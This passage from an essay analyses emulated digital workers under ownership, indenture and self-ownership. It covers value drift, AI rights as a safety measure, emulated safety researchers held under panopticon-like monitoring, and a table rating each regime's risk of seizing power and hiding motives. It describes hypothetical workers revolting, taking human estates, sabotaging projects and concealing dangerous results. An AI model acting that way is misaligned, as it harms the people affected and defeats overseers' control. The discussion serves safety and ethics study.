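How far the workers' values can drift depends on who judges each new template. Suppose a judge rejects any template that disagrees with her on more than 1 percent of a long list of moral questions. If the judge is always the previous template, 50 updates could change half the answers. Giving the first template a veto as well would limit total disagreement with her to 1 percent, but she would also block moral progress and any change of mind that depends on experience she lacks.

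Some changes also remove the wish to undo them. An emulation who edits herself to stop missing her family won't want the feeling back. Bostrom and Shulman expect employers, friends and political movements to pressure people to make such changes, and governments to coerce people into loyalty.

Hanson thinks trying to prevent drift is the greater mistake. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he argues that today's dominant human culture is drifting into dysfunction because it faces too little competition, and he cites falling populations as a result. In his view, a competitive economy of emulations or AI systems could restart healthy cultural evolution, but only if people leave those minds free to develop their own cultures. Keeping them servile and tied to human culture, he says, "looks a lot like slavery".

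Values would probably change fastest under self-ownership, and Hanson would welcome that. People who fear such drift and people who welcome it largely agree about what would happen, but they disagree about whether descendants with very different values are a loss.

### Whether fair treatment makes workers safer

Hanson's case in the post rests on cultural evolution, and he calls it inexplicable that anyone expects digital minds to exterminate humans. He doesn't argue that free emulations would have less reason to revolt, though the post's title might suggest it. His remark in *Prefer Law To Values* about very unhappy newcomers comes closer to that argument.

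The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that how AI systems treat people may depend on the rights people give them. Salib explains the idea in an interview, Filan (2025), *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*.

Part of the argument is easier to accept for emulations, because an emulation has a human mind and would presumably resent what humans resent. An owned worker who wants her freedom may have to take it by force. A self-owned worker is already free, and she could lose her savings and her legal claim on her hardware in a revolt.

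However, a worker without grievances can still be ambitious. Ada, the self-owned contract lawyer, earns 5 a month beyond her running costs of 100, while humans who do no work own fortunes. An estate that yields 1,000 a month would support ten more copies of her. A clan that wants more copies has a reason to take the estate even if every human has treated it well. One of Hanson's readers similarly objected that a culture shaped by hard competition wouldn't leave valuable resources to people too weak to defend them.

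Fair treatment also gives workers more power to do harm. Self-owned emulations could have money, private computers and perhaps votes, all of which would help them in a revolt. Denying them votes might make humans safer, but Bradley and Saad count disenfranchisement among the ten ways OpenMind wrongs Emma.

The argument has a deeper problem, because several of the other wrongs on their list are safety measures. OpenMind confines Emma, watches her constantly, deceives her about where she is, rewrites her beliefs and destroys the versions that fail. Bradley and Saad are concerned with the wrong done to Emma and don't claim that it would make her rebel. But if mistreatment causes revolts, a company that uses these measures is giving her a motive to rebel before it tests her for one.

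OpenMind might defend itself by giving Emma enough pleasure to make up for the harm, but a good deed doesn't usually excuse an injury to the same person, and it can't excuse injuries to versions of Emma who no longer exist. It could also claim that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, but if every company reasoned like that, they would create the race they feared.

OpenMind could also try to make Emma a willing servant. But its engineers can't write willingness into her when they create her, so they would have to train her to be willing, using the same methods that need justifying. Similarly, the company can't get her consent before starting the process that produces it.

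An emulation copied from one volunteer partly avoids this. The volunteer can agree before her scan to years of testing, including deceptions she isn't told about in advance. People already take part in psychology experiments on similar terms. But a copy might later change her mind, and her testers can't ask whether she has without revealing that she is being tested.

Bostrom and Shulman propose that a company could save the states of early AI systems it has to restrict, then compensate them once better law enforcement has made the restrictions unnecessary. The same could work for emulations, and would give a restricted worker a reason to wait. But she has to believe the promise, and a company that lies to her every day in tests will have trouble persuading her. Money held by an independent court or trust would be more convincing, if she could be sure that the institution was real.

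Fair treatment seems most useful against revolts that start from a grievance, especially among independent workers, who are likely to resent mistreatment most. It does less to prevent revolts driven by ambition. It also gives a worker some ability to refuse a harmful order, because she can quit without losing her life.

### Emulations as AI safety researchers

Trust matters even more if the work itself is dangerous. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon asks whether emulations could help people safely build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans at research, among other things. If a country or company has a four-year lead over its rivals, emulated researchers running at a thousand times human speed could turn it into 4,000 years of work on safety. Because emulations would speed up along with computers,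 AI programs wouldn't keep getting faster relative to the emulations studying them.

Salamon also suggested testing a researcher repeatedly, restarting her from the beginning, and giving her a carefully defined role. Salamon compared this arrangement to a panopticon, a prison in which guards can watch every inmate, and noted that moral objections might rule it out.

A docile researcher would suit this arrangement but might be wrong for the work. A safety researcher is valuable mainly because she tells her employer when a system isn't safe to build or release. An employer in a race will be tempted to overrule her, and a docile researcher will then help build it. Love of the work is more useful, since it could sustain someone through years of looking for obscure faults. But a researcher who mainly loves building AI may also not want to stop when a system is unsafe.

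Loyalty helps only if it is directed at the right thing. A researcher loyal to her company might hide a dangerous result from outsiders, and one loyal to humanity might sabotage a project she had misjudged. The safest choice is probably someone who enjoys finding faults, keeps her agreements, and refuses openly when she thinks an order is wrong. If she is mistaken, an open refusal delays her employer somewhat but lets him get a second opinion. That opinion should come from a different template, because her own copies would probably make the same mistake.

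Restarting researchers also slows the work. If each copy works for ten years and spends the first two reading her predecessors' notes, the project loses a fifth of its time. Without restarts, the researchers have 4,000 years to drift. Improving their minds is risky too, because, as Salamon put it, "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast".

She thought emulation would probably improve the chances of a good outcome, but was least certain that anyone could make it arrive before AGI. Faster computers, better brain imaging and progress in computational neuroscience bring emulation closer, but they also help people build brain-like AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that researchers can't reach whole emulations without first making partial ones, which would give AI developers dangerous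 capabilities before any emulated safety researcher existed.

The plan now looks less practical because, as Bradley and Saad note, deep learning is advancing much faster than brain emulation. In their story, emulation comes first only because governments halted more advanced AI after a series of catastrophes. Without such a halt, emulated researchers would probably arrive too late to make the first AGI safe.

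### The four dangers under each regime

This table compares the dangers, assuming each regime gets the kind of worker it tends to favor. Entries marked "evidenced" have at least weak support from history or an experiment on people, and those marked "argued" rest on reasoning alone.

| Regime | Seizing power | Obeying a harmful commander | Hiding motives | Drifting values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Low if workers are docile, higher if fear controls them (argued) | High (evidenced, by the obedience experiment) | High under threats (evidenced, by slave sales) | Low for short-lived copies (argued) |
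| Indenture | Low while workers expect release (argued) | Moderate, higher if lenders can resell contracts (argued) | High among workers who plan to leave (evidenced, by runaway servants) | Moderate, rising with the length of the term (argued) |
| Self-ownership | Moderate, with less grievance but more means (argued) | Low, since workers can refuse (argued) | Low toward employers (argued) | High (argued) |
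| Loyal clans | High if the clan's aims conflict with other people's (argued) | Low for outsiders' orders, high if someone captures the leadership (argued) | High toward outsiders (argued) | Low between updates, possibly high over many (argued) |
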